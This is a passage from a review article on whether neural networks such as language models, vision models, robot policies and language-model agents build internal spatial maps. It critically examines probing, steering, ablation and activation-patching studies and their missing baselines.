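where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The main assumption is that the score for two places depends only on the distance between them, and not on where on the map they are.

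Under this assumption, the word vectors vary in waves across the map. The slowest waves separate opposite sides, such as east and west, and faster ones add detail. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can then recover positions from the first few waves. For places on a regular grid in $D$ dimensions, the probe's squared error shrinks roughly as $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of components it uses. On a two-dimensional map, halving the squared error therefore takes about four times as many components.

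Real places don't lie on a grid, so Karkada and colleagues computed the waves numerically for the 48 contiguous US states. By eye, the predicted patterns resembled those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. The researchers left out Gemma's leading component because it separated states with one-token names from those with two-token names. Their tests on months and years are more exact.

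The theory mainly concerns where the maps come from. If it is right, a language model's internal map of geography comes from regularities in its training text, not from a need to navigate. That would be evidence that it has a different origin from the blind agent's internal map of its environment.

There may still be a link to other small networks. Someone walking through a town sees neighbouring landmarks close together in time, much as the names of neighbouring towns appear close together in text. Karkada and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict the next position on such walks would develop similar waves. They didn't test this, but it could help explain why GPT-2 developed a map from random walks but not from shortest paths.

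### How much the associations explain

Barenholtz measured how much spatial information word associations carry about the places on Gurnee and Tegmark's list. The averaged word vectors described earlier are the same for Paris in France and Paris in Texas, so he added a second set with one vector per Wikipedia article. Each vector is computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. Neither set involves running the place name through a neural network.

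| Representation | $R^2$ (latitude, longitude) | Median error | Correlation with latitude within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

The article vectors match Pythia on $R^2$. Barenholtz also scored a predictor that is given each place's country and predicts the average position of places in that country. It reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. On a world map, $R^2$ therefore mostly measures whether a predictor gets the country right.

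Ordinary vocabulary can provide much of the information a probe needs to estimate where a place is. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while the names of western places have vectors closer to those of American universities. None of these words states a location, but the probe can combine thousands of such associations.

A map made from word associations can still be a map, because the broad definition used here doesn't depend on how the information got there. Karkada and colleagues also give a reason to think that such maps depend on more than which names occur together. They removed every association between month names from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words provided the missing information, because "ski" is associated with December and "beach" with August. They argue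 that location also affects much of the vocabulary, which would make spatial maps similarly robust, but they ran the experiment only on months.

Llama-2's predictions are also much more precise. Half fall within 758 km of the true location, while half of those from the article vectors fall within 2,448 km. The article vectors did worse despite having an advantage, since each was already matched to the right place and they were learned from the same encyclopaedia that supplied the list.

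Another of Barenholtz's tests provides the best evidence that Llama-2 has more than country labels. He removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear model could predict from a place's country. This destroyed the world map, as expected, but a new probe trained on what remained could still order places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what the word vectors shared with Llama-2.

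Llama-2 therefore encodes some information about geography within countries, including some that the static vectors lack. Barenholtz points out that richer word associations could also explain this advantage, but he doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world, and he says his comparisons can't settle the question. The question bears more on how the model represents spatial information than on whether it does, because a probe could perform well using thousands of regional cues that don't form a single coordinate system.

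### Scenes in one sentence

A model can't use stored knowledge to locate a cup in an invented scene, because the cup's position isn't in its training text. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) mainly tested a Llama model with three billion parameters. They combined 61 household objects and six relations into sentences that place one object above, below, in front of, behind, or to the left or right of another.

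Linear probes identified the spatial relation with perfect accuracy at all three reported layers, even for objects left out of training. But the input sentence states the relation, so a program that searched for the word "above" would also score 100%, and an untrained network might do nearly as well. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model has built an internal representation of the scene.

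The arrangement of the probes' directions is more informative. If the model represented the relations as directions in space, the directions for "above" and "left" should add up to the one for "diagonally above and to the left". Tehenan and colleagues compared such sums with the average activations for the diagonal relations. In the full activations, the two differed by an average of about 67 degrees, where 0 would be a perfect match and 90 would mean they were unrelated.

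The match became close only after the researchers projected everything onto the few directions along which the relations differ most. The average angle then fell to 6 degrees for relations in a plane, although some three-dimensional combinations were still more than 30 degrees off. The projection may remove irrelevant differences in wording, but it also reduces the vectors from thousands of entries to two or three, which makes a good match much easier to get. Tehenan and colleagues don't report how well randomly chosen directions would match after the same projection.

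They then added the direction for a relation to the activations and asked the model where the object was. It named the intended relation in 446 of 600 cases, or 74.3%:

| Relation | Success |
|---|---|
| Above, below, left | 100% each |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

Tehenan and colleagues suspect that "in front of" is harder to steer because it covers several tokens. That wouldn't explain why steering worked far worse for "behind".

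The larger problem is that the test counted a success whenever the model named the right word. Adding a direction learned from sentences that contain "left" could simply make that word more likely. If the edit moved the cup to the left of the table in an internal map, the model should also answer that the table is to the right of the cup. If the prompt says a book is on the cup, the model should place the book to the left of the table too. Tehenan and colleagues report no such tests, so their steering shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but not that it moves an object in a scene.

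The study shows that the relation is present, which the prompt guarantees, and gives some evidence that its format is linear. We can learn little from it about maps like the blind agent's, because each scene has only two objects and nothing moves.

### Scenes that take several steps

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used problems whose answers are not in the prompt's wording. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B in English, Chinese and Arabic on three tasks:

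- **Relations:** The prompt places several objects relative to one another and asks about two that it never compares directly.
- **Headings:** The model starts facing one of four directions, follows a series of turns and has to give its final heading.
- **Positions:** The model starts at the origin of a three-dimensional grid, follows moves, rotations and other operations, and has to give the final coordinates.

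Each question had four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. The model had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. In English, the instruction-trained version of Qwen correctly answered 49% of relation questions, 28% of heading questions and 62% of position questions.

Linear probes recovered some of the layout. On Qwen, $R^2$ peaked at 0.37 for the relative position of the two objects and 0.40 for the final coordinates, both in English. For headings, $R^2$ was about zero at every layer and the model answered heading questions at close to chance, so it probably did not track its heading.

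Unlike the small blind agent, which receives its heading at every step, a language model following "turn left" and "turn right" instructions has to keep track of its own heading. The position task did not require this because its moves ran along fixed axes.

An and colleagues report neither an untrained baseline nor an input baseline, and a probe might reach an $R^2$ of 0.37 even if the model does not represent a layout. In their example of a relation question, D is behind C, B is left of A, C is behind B, and E is right of D, and the task is to say where E is relative to A. The words "left" and "right" cancel out and "behind" occurs twice, so the answer is "behind". Counting words gives this answer without locating any of the objects in between. Counting fails when the description branches, so it would produce a moderate score rather than a perfect one. A probe on the word counts would show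 how much of the 0.37 they leave unexplained.

The results for Llama-3-8B show that a model's probe scores can be a poor guide to how well it answers questions. Its probe scores were about the same as Qwen's, 0.38 and 0.39, but it answered at most 4% of questions correctly in any task or language. A score so far below guessing suggests that it often failed to give its answer as a letter, in which case we can learn little about its spatial abilities from its accuracy.

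### Do the models use the layout?

An and colleagues next patched activations in the position task. They changed one operation in the prompt, for example from "move left" to "move right", and copied activations from the run with the changed prompt into the original run. The model's output moved towards the answer for the changed prompt, most strongly when they patched layers 14 to 18. Patching the final layers had little effect.

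This is the right kind of test, but some important details are missing. An and colleagues don't say which tokens they patched or how often the model switched to the answer that the changed prompt called for. The final layer's activations at the last token determine the model's answer, so patching them should have changed the answer more reliably than patching anything else. The weak effect of patching the final layer suggests that they patched other tokens or only part of the activations.

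Their ablations are harder to interpret. Removing the sparse-autoencoder features that mattered most for spatial answers lowered accuracy by 14.5% in the position task and by 29% in the heading task, while removing non-spatial features had almost no effect. But the model's heading accuracy was already close to chance and no probe could decode the heading, so the model had little spatial ability to lose. Removing those features may have damaged something else, such as the model's ability to choose between the four letters.

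An and colleagues describe the representations as short-lived because probe scores in the instruction-trained Qwen peaked in the middle layers and then fell sharply. Their table doesn't show this pattern for the base version of the same model, which scored best at layer 31. The fall is also weaker evidence against a spatial map than it sounds, because the last layers have to produce one letter, and the coordinates have no further use once the model has chosen it. In GPT-2's foraging model, too, the last layers grouped locations by the moves they allowed.

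The tasks shared only 12% to 18% of their spatial features, which is the most important finding for a comparison with navigating agents. An and colleagues contrast this with cognitive maps in animals, which support many kinds of spatial problem at once. The true overlap could be higher, since they trained the autoencoders on a small amount of text, at whichever layer gave the best probe score for each task. Still, these results show no sign of a single map that the model uses for every spatial question.

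The study provides evidence that the model holds partial spatial information about a scene it has just read, and some evidence that the model uses this information. It does not support a shared format, because the format seems to change even between tasks in the same model. None of the scene studies tests how this information originates, because none varied how the models were trained.

Both scene studies are also limited to models with at most eight billion parameters, and An and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently. They also suspect that models do better when they can write out intermediate positions, because the text then holds information that the activations would otherwise have to carry.

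## Spatial information in vision models and robot policies

Unlike a language model that reads about an invented room, a robot has to cross real ones. The networks that control robots do a job much like the blind agent's, and many of them start from the same large models of images and text that other AI systems use. If maps arise wherever a network has to navigate, these networks are a good place to look for them.

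### A sighted robot with a memory

*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied a sighted agent that learned in simulated buildings and then drove a real robot. The agent trained for 500 million simulated steps and was rewarded for getting closer to a goal and penalized for collisions. The experiments on the real robot covered 262 episodes.

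Like the blind agent, this one keeps a hidden state in a recurrent network, but it has much richer inputs. It receives a colour image, distance readings from four depth sensors, the position of the goal, its previous action and two estimates of its own position, one from the wheels and one from a laser-based localisation program. The network then outputs one of 28 combinations of forward speed and turning speed.

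The simulator also imitated the real robot's acceleration and braking, whereas navigation agents usually train with instant, exact movements. The agent reached its goal in 92.5% of real episodes, compared with 10% for a similar agent trained without realistic motion. A robot that can't stop instantly must also use its memory to anticipate where it will be.

### What a probe finds in the robot's memory

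Janny and colleagues trained a probe to predict which parts of a 3-by-3-metre square around the robot were occupied. They trained it on other buildings in simulation, then tested it in their own building, both in simulation and with the real robot. When they laid the probe's predictions over the building's floor plan, the two matched closely, even around doors and glass walls.

The researchers assembled the picture of the whole building by combining squares from many moments and several episodes, placing each one using the robot's estimated position. The network may never have held more than one square at a time.

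The paper gives no overall score for these maps and has neither an untrained baseline nor an input baseline. Both baselines matter more here than they did for the blind agent, because the current depth readings already contain much of what the probe had to predict. The errors also suggest that the probe relied on the current view, because they were large in the sensors' blind spots. A moving robot has often just seen what is now in a blind spot, so a good memory of the layout should have filled in at least some of these gaps.

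The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the robot's future position from its current hidden state, with a separate probe for each of the next 20 steps (about six seconds in all). In new scenes the average error was 0.77 metres, over a period in which the robot could travel several metres. A version that also received the goal and one action had an error of 0.44 metres, but that action came from just before the moment being predicted, so it contained some information about the future.

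Janny and colleagues conclude that the memory holds a short-range plan and a model of the robot's own motion. That is plausible, but a simple forecast from the robot's velocity and the goal's position might predict its path nearly as well. The network receives both as inputs, and a robot in open space will mostly keep moving towards its goal. Even a plan would have to cover only where the robot is about to go, not the rest of the room.

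The researchers found no evidence of correct long-range plans. In one episode, the robot tried a route that a person could have ruled out from the starting point. They call this "tunnel vision".

### Erasing the memory

Janny and colleagues' evidence that the robot remembers which areas it has explored comes from setting its hidden state to zero while it was driving, rather than from a probe. Each time, they also restarted the coordinate system, because the robot may use its memory to work out where the goal now is.

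| When the memory was erased | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 metres of the goal (normal setting) | 100% | 63.3% |
| Also every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
| Also every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
| Also every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |
| Never | 40% | 32.3% |

Never erasing the memory was by far the worst option. A freshly erased memory helped the robot with the last metre and kept it from stopping too early, so old information was harmful at the end of a trip.

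The memory was useful earlier in the trip. The researchers report that the robot with frequent erasures lost track of where it had already been and got stuck. The size of the loss is uncertain because the reported rates appear to come from different sets of episodes. The 100% comes from a subset of 14 episodes, which can't produce rates such as 85% or 75%. Those rates fit the full set of 20, on which the same agent averaged 92.5% over four runs. If they do come from the full set, the gap between erasing every 30 seconds and every 3 seconds is only two episodes.

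With at most three seconds of memory, the robot still reached its goal three times out of four, whereas the blind agent almost never succeeded without memory. The sighted robot seems to need its memory mainly after a dead end, to avoid trying the same route again. A short record of failed routes would be enough for that.

### Do the two studies of sighted agents conflict?

Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing map in their agent with a depth camera, so the robot's decoded surroundings look like a contradiction. But the two studies differ in almost every respect:

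| | Agent with a depth camera | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One depth camera | Colour camera and four depth sensors |
| Movement in training | Fixed steps and turns | Speeds, with realistic acceleration and braking |
| Knowledge of its position | Exact | Noisy estimates |
| What the probe had to decode | Ground along the whole path | A small square around the robot |
| When | At the end of the trip | Throughout the trip |
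| Same probe on an untrained network | About as good | Not reported |

The earlier probe had to recover places the agent had already left, while the later one had to recover only the robot's immediate surroundings. A network could easily encode its current surroundings without encoding places visited earlier.

The baselines matter even more. The depth-camera agent's map had a better raw score than the blind agent's, and it stopped looking like evidence only when compared with the untrained network's map. The robot's maps haven't been compared with an untrained network's and could well fail that test, so the two results don't conflict.

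The robot may still have a better short-term map than the earlier agent. It has to act on noisy position estimates and slightly outdated observations, and remembering where a wall was a moment ago would help with both. This reason for having a map differs from the blind agent's, and would favour a small map that the robot constantly replaces. The erasure results fit the conjecture that networks develop lasting maps only when nothing simpler works, because this robot could usually manage with what it could see at the time. But they don't test the conjecture, since no experiment varied how much the robot could see.

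### Robot policies built on a language model

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements. One of the best known, OpenVLA, has seven billion parameters and learned from nearly a million demonstrations on real robots. It is built on Llama 2, the language model in which Gurnee and Tegmark found geographical coordinates.

OpenVLA is thousands of times larger than the blind agent, but it has no memory of earlier steps. At each step it receives the current image and the instruction, and computes a small movement of the robot's arm and gripper. Anything a probe finds in its activations must therefore come from that input or from general knowledge in the weights, not from a remembered map of the room.

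*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for relations between objects in the hidden layers of OpenVLA. The researchers recorded five successful attempts by the model at each of ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to put a black bowl on a plate. They then trained linear probes on all 33 hidden layers to predict facts such as whether the bowl was on the plate or to the left of another object. On attempts left out of training, the probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers. The researchers had expected object relations to appear in earlier layers than facts about the robot's actions, but they didn't find this pattern.

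One easy way to get a high score on this test is to guess the more common answer for each fact, since the researchers removed only facts that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames.

The second is to use the instruction, which distinguishes the tasks by describing where the bowl is, for instance between the plate and a small dish. Apart from a second black bowl, the other objects started in the same places in every task. A probe could therefore identify the task from the words and infer much of the initial layout. The study is reasonable evidence that OpenVLA's activations contain information about the relations between objects, but it doesn't show how much of this information comes from vision.

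### When the probe finds the object and the gripper misses

*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) decoded three-dimensional positions from OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, using a nonlinear probe trained on 50,000 examples. The probe's $R^2$ peaked at 0.968 at layer 8 and fell gradually to 0.934 by layer 28.

Layer 8's score fell to 0.926 when the researchers averaged all the image tokens into a single vector. Each token corresponds to one patch of the picture, so part of the information lies in which token responds to the object. This is the layout of the current image, stored patch by patch, whereas a recurrent agent has only a single memory vector.

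The scoring was also generous. The researchers matched each predicted position with a true one in the way that gave the best overall fit, so the probe had to locate the objects but not identify each one. A separate program then tracked each object from frame to frame, so the continuity over time came from outside the model.

The most interesting result comes from 300 episodes in which the objects were in unfamiliar places. Zhang and colleagues compared the probe's error with the gripper's distance from the target when it first closed:

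| Episodes | Probe's error | Gripper's error |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

Their text gives 12.4 cm for the probe on failed episodes. They conclude that the model still represents the target's position accurately and fails only in turning this into movement. If so, this large trained system contains the correct spatial information even when it fails to act on it.

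However, "exclusively" is too strong. The probe's error was three times as large on failed episodes, and a 10 cm error could be enough to miss a small object. The probe may also have computed positions from image features that the policy never uses to determine position. Zhang and colleagues report no untrained or image-only baseline that could rule this out.

The decoded positions were accurate enough to help a program detect failed grasps and correct the arm. With this program, success rose from 69.6% to 74.1% on a standard set of altered scenes. Like the second blind agent with its transplanted memory, the program could use information from another network. It also used the gripper's own sensors, so the improvement can't be attributed to the probe alone.

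### Steering a robot arm

Gripper errors are only indirect evidence of whether a policy uses the information a probe decodes. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) intervened on the activations of OpenVLA-OFT while it put two mugs on two plates in simulation. Linear probes on its last layer predicted the mugs' current coordinates with $R^2$ values between 0.58 and 0.97.

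A second kind of probe predicted how far each mug would move if the arm carried out a given series of eight movements. To collect data, the researchers reset the simulator to each of 404 states and tried 32 different series from each one. The probe had the form

$$\text{change in position} \approx z^\top L\, s$$

where $z$ holds the activations in compressed form, $s$ summarises the movements and $L$ is a table of learned weights. Because the formula multiplies $z$ and $s$, the same movement can have different effects in different states. Raising the gripper lifts a mug, for example, only if the gripper is holding it.

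This probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.98, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that the model encodes what an action will do to the objects. But a probe that did not use the movements scored between 0.66 and 0.91, because the 32 series were all variations on the one the model had chosen. Much of the difference might come from information about which mug the gripper is holding, since a held mug moves with the gripper. This information is useful, but it is far less than a model of the scene.

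To try to change where the objects ended up, the researchers first pushed the activations along the direction that the ordinary probe uses for a mug's height. Across the range of pushes they compared, this moved the white mug down by 2.2 mm. They then calculated a different direction by working back from the desired outcome through the part of the network that produces the movements. Pushing along this direction raised the mug by 12.9 mm. Across seven quantities, a stronger push along a direction calculated this way had a larger effect in 138 of 140 cases.

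Jeong and colleagues conclude that being able to decode a quantity isn't the same as being able to control it. The successful directions also provide little evidence about maps. Changing the last layer along these directions makes the arm lift the mug by altering the model's decision about how to move, without necessarily changing its representation of where the mug is.

The unsuccessful directions come closer to testing a map. When the researchers pushed the policy's activations along the ordinary probe's direction for the arm's own height, the arm ended up 4.2 mm lower, which they count as a failure. Yet lowering the arm would be the right response if the edit made the policy act as though its arm were too high. The results for other quantities were mixed, so this is only a hint. A clearer test would shift a mug's decoded position at an earlier layer and check whether the gripper reaches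 for the false position.

### Objects that have left the picture

OpenVLA's lack of memory leaves open whether large vision models can represent places that are no longer visible. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, tested ten large pretrained models on videos from a camera moving through indoor scenes. The models included image and video encoders (networks that turn pictures or clips into activations), video generators and a vision-language model. The researchers froze each model and trained probes for four levels of ability:

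| Level | What the probe had to predict | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Visible structure | Depth, camera position, separate objects, and matching points in two views | 98% accuracy on matching points |
| Objects out of view | The direction of an object that the camera saw earlier | Average error of 33° |
| Change under movement | The model's activations for a future view, given the camera's movement | Correct view picked from 828 in 24% of cases |
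| Use for action | A camera movement towards a goal view | Progress in 60% of cases |

Fast3R, a model trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions, scored best at the first, second and fourth levels. Its training data included some of the test scenes, which may partly explain its lead.

Errors for objects out of view ranged from 33° for Fast3R to 71° for the video generator CogVideoX, and seven of the ten models had average errors above 50°. Even a model that did well on visible scenes could do poorly on hidden objects. The image encoder DINOv2 was the best at separating objects and close to the best on depth, but its error for hidden objects was 65°.

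Success on this level correlated most strongly with the ability to estimate the camera's position, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across the ten models. This makes sense because pointing to an object behind the camera requires relating the current view to an earlier one.

However, this was a much easier test of memory than the blind agent faced, because these probes received activations from the whole clip, including the frames where the object was visible. They also received a description of the object, taken from the model's activations in those frames.

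That description may have revealed much of the answer. As a control, Yin and colleagues blanked all the visual activations in four models but kept the description. The error rose by 14° for the generator Wan and 10° for the video encoder V-JEPA2, but did not change reliably for CogVideoX or VideoMAE, another video encoder. VideoMAE had the second-best score of all ten models, so a probe can apparently do well on this task without using much of what the camera recorded along the way. Shuffling the earlier frames changed the error by no more than 1° in any of the four models.

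All eight models in the comparison became less accurate on hidden objects when the clip grew from 8 frames to 24, and VideoMAE's error rose from 30° to 55°. The longer clips also ended in a different place, so the extra length may not be the only cause. Still, this differs greatly from the blind agent, which benefited from about 1,000 steps of history.

### From prediction to action

At the third level, the probes had to predict the model's activations after the camera moved. In a separate test, V-JEPA2's probe picked the right future view 13% of the time, while a baseline that assumed nothing changed and reused the last frame's activations was right 20% of the time. The probe did use the camera movement, since on an easier version of the task it scored 19 percentage points higher when given the correct movement than when given a wrong one.

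Genuine path integration also depends on the order of movements, since turning left before walking forward leads to a different place than turning left afterward. Yin and colleagues found that swapping two movements had no reliable effect on the predictions for either model they tested. But a network trained the same way on the true geometry also failed this test, so the failure may come from the training method rather than the vision models.

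V-JEPA2 has its own predictor, so it was possible to test whether its predicted activations encode spatial information in the same format as its activations from real views. A depth probe trained on real views had an error of 0.182 on new ones. On the predicted activations, its error was 0.246, slightly worse than always guessing a typical room layout (0.241). A new probe trained on the predictions reduced the error to 0.223. Some spatial information was still there, but in a format the first probe couldn't decode. If the format can differ between real views and predictions within one model, it would be surprising to find the same format in a blind agent and a robot policy.

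Performance dropped most clearly at the fourth level, where the task was to predict which of two movements made more progress towards a goal. Probes on four models were correct in 76% to 80% of cases, compared with 68% for a probe given only the movements. Giving the full probes the wrong goal lowered their accuracy considerably, so the goal information helped.

That help disappeared when the probes had to produce a movement themselves. Changing the goal turned the predicted movement by 30° to 46°, but probes given the correct goal made no more progress than probes given a goal from another scene. This is only weak evidence that the information couldn't guide movement at all, because the probes were shallow and were trained on about 1,000 short trajectories. The result does show that a system can respond strongly to a goal without moving towards it more often.

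### Does size help?

Yin and colleagues didn't compare different sizes of the same model, so their results can't isolate the effect of scale. Across models, there is no sign that size alone helps with objects out of view. The 30-billion-parameter video generator LingBot-video had the second-largest error, at 70°, compared with 36° for the far smaller VideoMAE.

Four of the models use versions of the same "Large" vision transformer, so they are roughly similar in size. Their errors ranged from 33° for Fast3R to 65° for DINOv2. DINOv2 was trained on still images, whereas the other three were trained on videos or several views of the same scene, which may explain its larger error. But training on video isn't enough, because the video generators were also trained on it and their errors were all above 55°.

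## Spatial maps in the activations of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. On each call, the program describes the current situation in a prompt, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out. Such an agent has much less need than the blind agent to keep a map in its activations.

A language-model agent's prompt usually describes its surroundings, often along with its earlier observations, and the model can look all of this up through attention. Many models also write out their reasoning before acting, so an intermediate result such as "the goal is two columns to the right" can stay in the text.

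The prompt also makes probe results harder to interpret. The blind agent's floor plans included walls that did not appear in any of its inputs. When a probe finds a wall in a language model's activations, the prompt usually already contained a symbol for that wall. The model may have worked out a layout, or its activations may only preserve enough of the text for a probe to recover the wall.

### A grid of text

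Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B square grids 7 to 15 cells wide, ranging from empty rooms to dense mazes. Each cell was a single token for a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal, and the rows and columns were numbered. At each step the model received the whole current grid, reasoned briefly and chose to go up, down, left or right. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest.

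The researchers recorded activations at three formatting tokens between the end of the prompt and the start of the model's reasoning. These tokens have no spatial content, so any information about the grid in their activations must have arrived through attention. The probe received these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what that cell contained. Repeating this for every cell produced a map.

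The cell accuracies given earlier, 75.7% for a probe with a hidden layer and 39.1% for a linear one, are for 11-by-11 grids. Neither the main text nor the appendices report an untrained baseline or an input baseline for these maps. Arghal and colleagues have published their code, data and trained probes, so other researchers could add both.

The overall score means little without baselines. In the example grids in the prompt, the outermost cells are walls. If this is also true of the test grids, a rule that labels every outer cell "wall" and every inner cell "open" would do well without using the model at all. On an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls, it would get 119 of the 121 cells right. On a typical maze of that size with only one route between any two places, it would get about 87 right, or 72%.

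The probe may do no better than this rule overall because the researchers repeated examples of the rarer cell types in its training data until all types were equally common. This makes a probe predict "agent" or "goal" too often.

But the probe usually found the agent and the goal, which the rule would never do. Depending on grid size, it labelled the agent's cell correctly 72% to 100% of the time and the goal's cell 83% to 99% of the time. It also labelled neighbouring cells as the agent or goal, which is why the decoded maps look blurred. The most probable cell for each was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on 15-by-15 grids, where two random inner cells would average more than eight steps apart.

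This is reasonable evidence that the model carries the rough positions of the agent and the goal forward to tokens after the grid. The map contains much less information about walls. Everything in the map is already in the prompt, where a simple text search would find both positions exactly.

### Why the linear probe did so badly

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But their linear probe was at a disadvantage, as we can see in the example of a three-cell corridor.

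Suppose a network has three activations, and each is 1 if the matching cell is a wall and 0 if it is open. This is as linear as a map can be, and three separate linear probes, one per cell, would read it perfectly. A single linear probe that also receives the cell's number $x$ has to calculate

$$\text{wall score} = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + w_3a_3 + ux + b$$

and answer "wall" if the score is positive. Within any one corridor, only $x$ changes from cell to cell, so the score rises or falls in a straight line. The middle cell's score is always the average of the scores at the two ends. If both ends are walls, the probe must call the middle a wall too, even when it is open.

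A probe with a hidden layer avoids the problem because it can use the cell's number to select which activation to read. The linear probe cannot do this, so it would have done badly on GPT-OSS-20B even if the model stored its grid linearly.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) later tested the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, with fairer linear probes that had a separate output for each cell of a 5-by-5 grid. The probes labeled 96.3% of cells correctly, compared with about 61% for always giving each position its most common label. The grids were smaller than in the earlier study and the prompt listed cells by their coordinates, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. Still, this result makes it doubtful that the model's spatial information is mostly encoded nonlinearly.

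### Before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also probed the tokens between the end of the model's reasoning and its answer. The probes' overall accuracy fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, and the agent and the goal became harder to locate.

Some other information became easier to decode after reasoning. A separate probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it. The earlier activations gave better predictions for sequences of five or more moves, although only 7.3% of five-move sequences were predicted entirely correctly. Linear predictions of the distance to the goal improved slightly after reasoning, with $R^2$ rising from 0.42 to 0.47.

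Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's activations, shifting their emphasis from the surroundings to the next move. This fits the results and is plausible because, by the time the model has finished reasoning, its text probably contains the chosen move, and the model only has to repeat it in the tokens that follow.

A similar drop in the blind agent would mean that it had lost information about part of the house, but GPT-OSS-20B still has the grid in its prompt. These tokens may also still carry the information in a different format. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers trained a new probe on the later activations, and an old probe would do worse even if only the format had changed.

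### Do the moves fit the decoded map?

If the model acts on the decoded map, errors in the map should help explain its mistakes. To test this, Arghal and colleagues took the map decoded at each step, kept only the most probable cell for the agent and for the goal, and worked out the best moves on the resulting map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among these best moves.

That is lower than the share that were optimal on the true grid, which averages 86.9% across the five grid sizes. Most good moves will also be optimal on a roughly correct map, whether or not the model uses that map. For example, if the goal is far up and to the right in an open room, both "up" and "right" are optimal, and moving the goal by one or two cells rarely changes that.

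The more interesting cases are those in which a move was optimal on only one of the two grids. Arghal and colleagues report that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many failures come from a poor internal picture rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. An appendix gives the opposite figure, the share of moves that were wrong on the decoded map but right on the true grid. Combining the two gives the following shares of all moves:

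| Grid | Optimal only on the true grid | Optimal only on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 13.1% | 12.8% |

When the true grid and the decoded map conflicted, the model's moves on the smallest grids fitted the true grid more than six times as often as the decoded map. On the largest grids, the moves were about evenly split. This could mean that the model relies more on a blurred map when the grid is large. But the decoded maps are also less accurate on large grids, so some bad moves will fit them by chance. For example, if the goal is one row above the agent and the model moves down, the move will look correct on a map that places the goal two rows too low.

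The researchers could measure this effect by randomly shifting the true positions of the agent and the goal by the probe's typical error, but they report no such comparison. If the model's mistakes fitted the shifted grids as often as the decoded ones, the decoded map would not explain the mistakes.

They tried to allow for the blur by counting a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. With enough candidates, the model's moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true grid. This was almost bound to happen, because each extra candidate can only add to the moves that count as right.

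### What the patches replaced

Arghal and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model uses this spatial information, with activation patching on 7-by-7 grids. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from one run into the other at one of four places: the whole grid in the prompt, only the changed cells, the formatting tokens before reasoning, or the formatting tokens after reasoning.

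Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. According to the main text, patching all layers at once changed it only when applied to the grid's tokens or to the token just before the answer.

Neither successful replacement is evidence of a map. Later tokens receive information about the grid only through the activations at the grid's tokens, so replacing those activations at every layer is nearly the same as replacing the grid in the prompt. Replacing the activations at every layer for the token just before the answer copies the decision itself.

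The failure at the tokens before reasoning is more informative, because that is where the probe found the map. If replacing every layer there had no effect, the model didn't depend on that copy of the map and probably reread the grid while reasoning. The lack of effect needs confirming, because the appendix reports that patching all layers always worked and doesn't separate the results by where the patch was applied.

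The failed single-layer edits are weaker evidence because later layers may have undone them, as happened in Othello-GPT. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers, and they say the causal question is open.

Spatial information of this kind can control movement in other transformers. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes one that navigates between intersections and keeps a running estimate of its position. Its residual stream also contains a "compass", a set of directions arranged in a circle that encodes which way the goal lies. When the researchers steered the compass, the model followed the new heading for 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees. When they ablated it, the model still made legal moves but had severe difficulty reaching distant goals.

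The edit changed behaviour in a specific way, and removing the compass damaged one skill but left another intact. This kind of evidence is missing for GPT-OSS-20B, although a heading contains much less information than a map.

### A grid the agent sees only in part

An agent that can see only nearby cells should have more use for a map. Arghal and colleagues avoided grids with this restricted view because the models performed poorly on them, but Luo and colleagues used a grid in which the agent sees only the four adjacent cells at each step.

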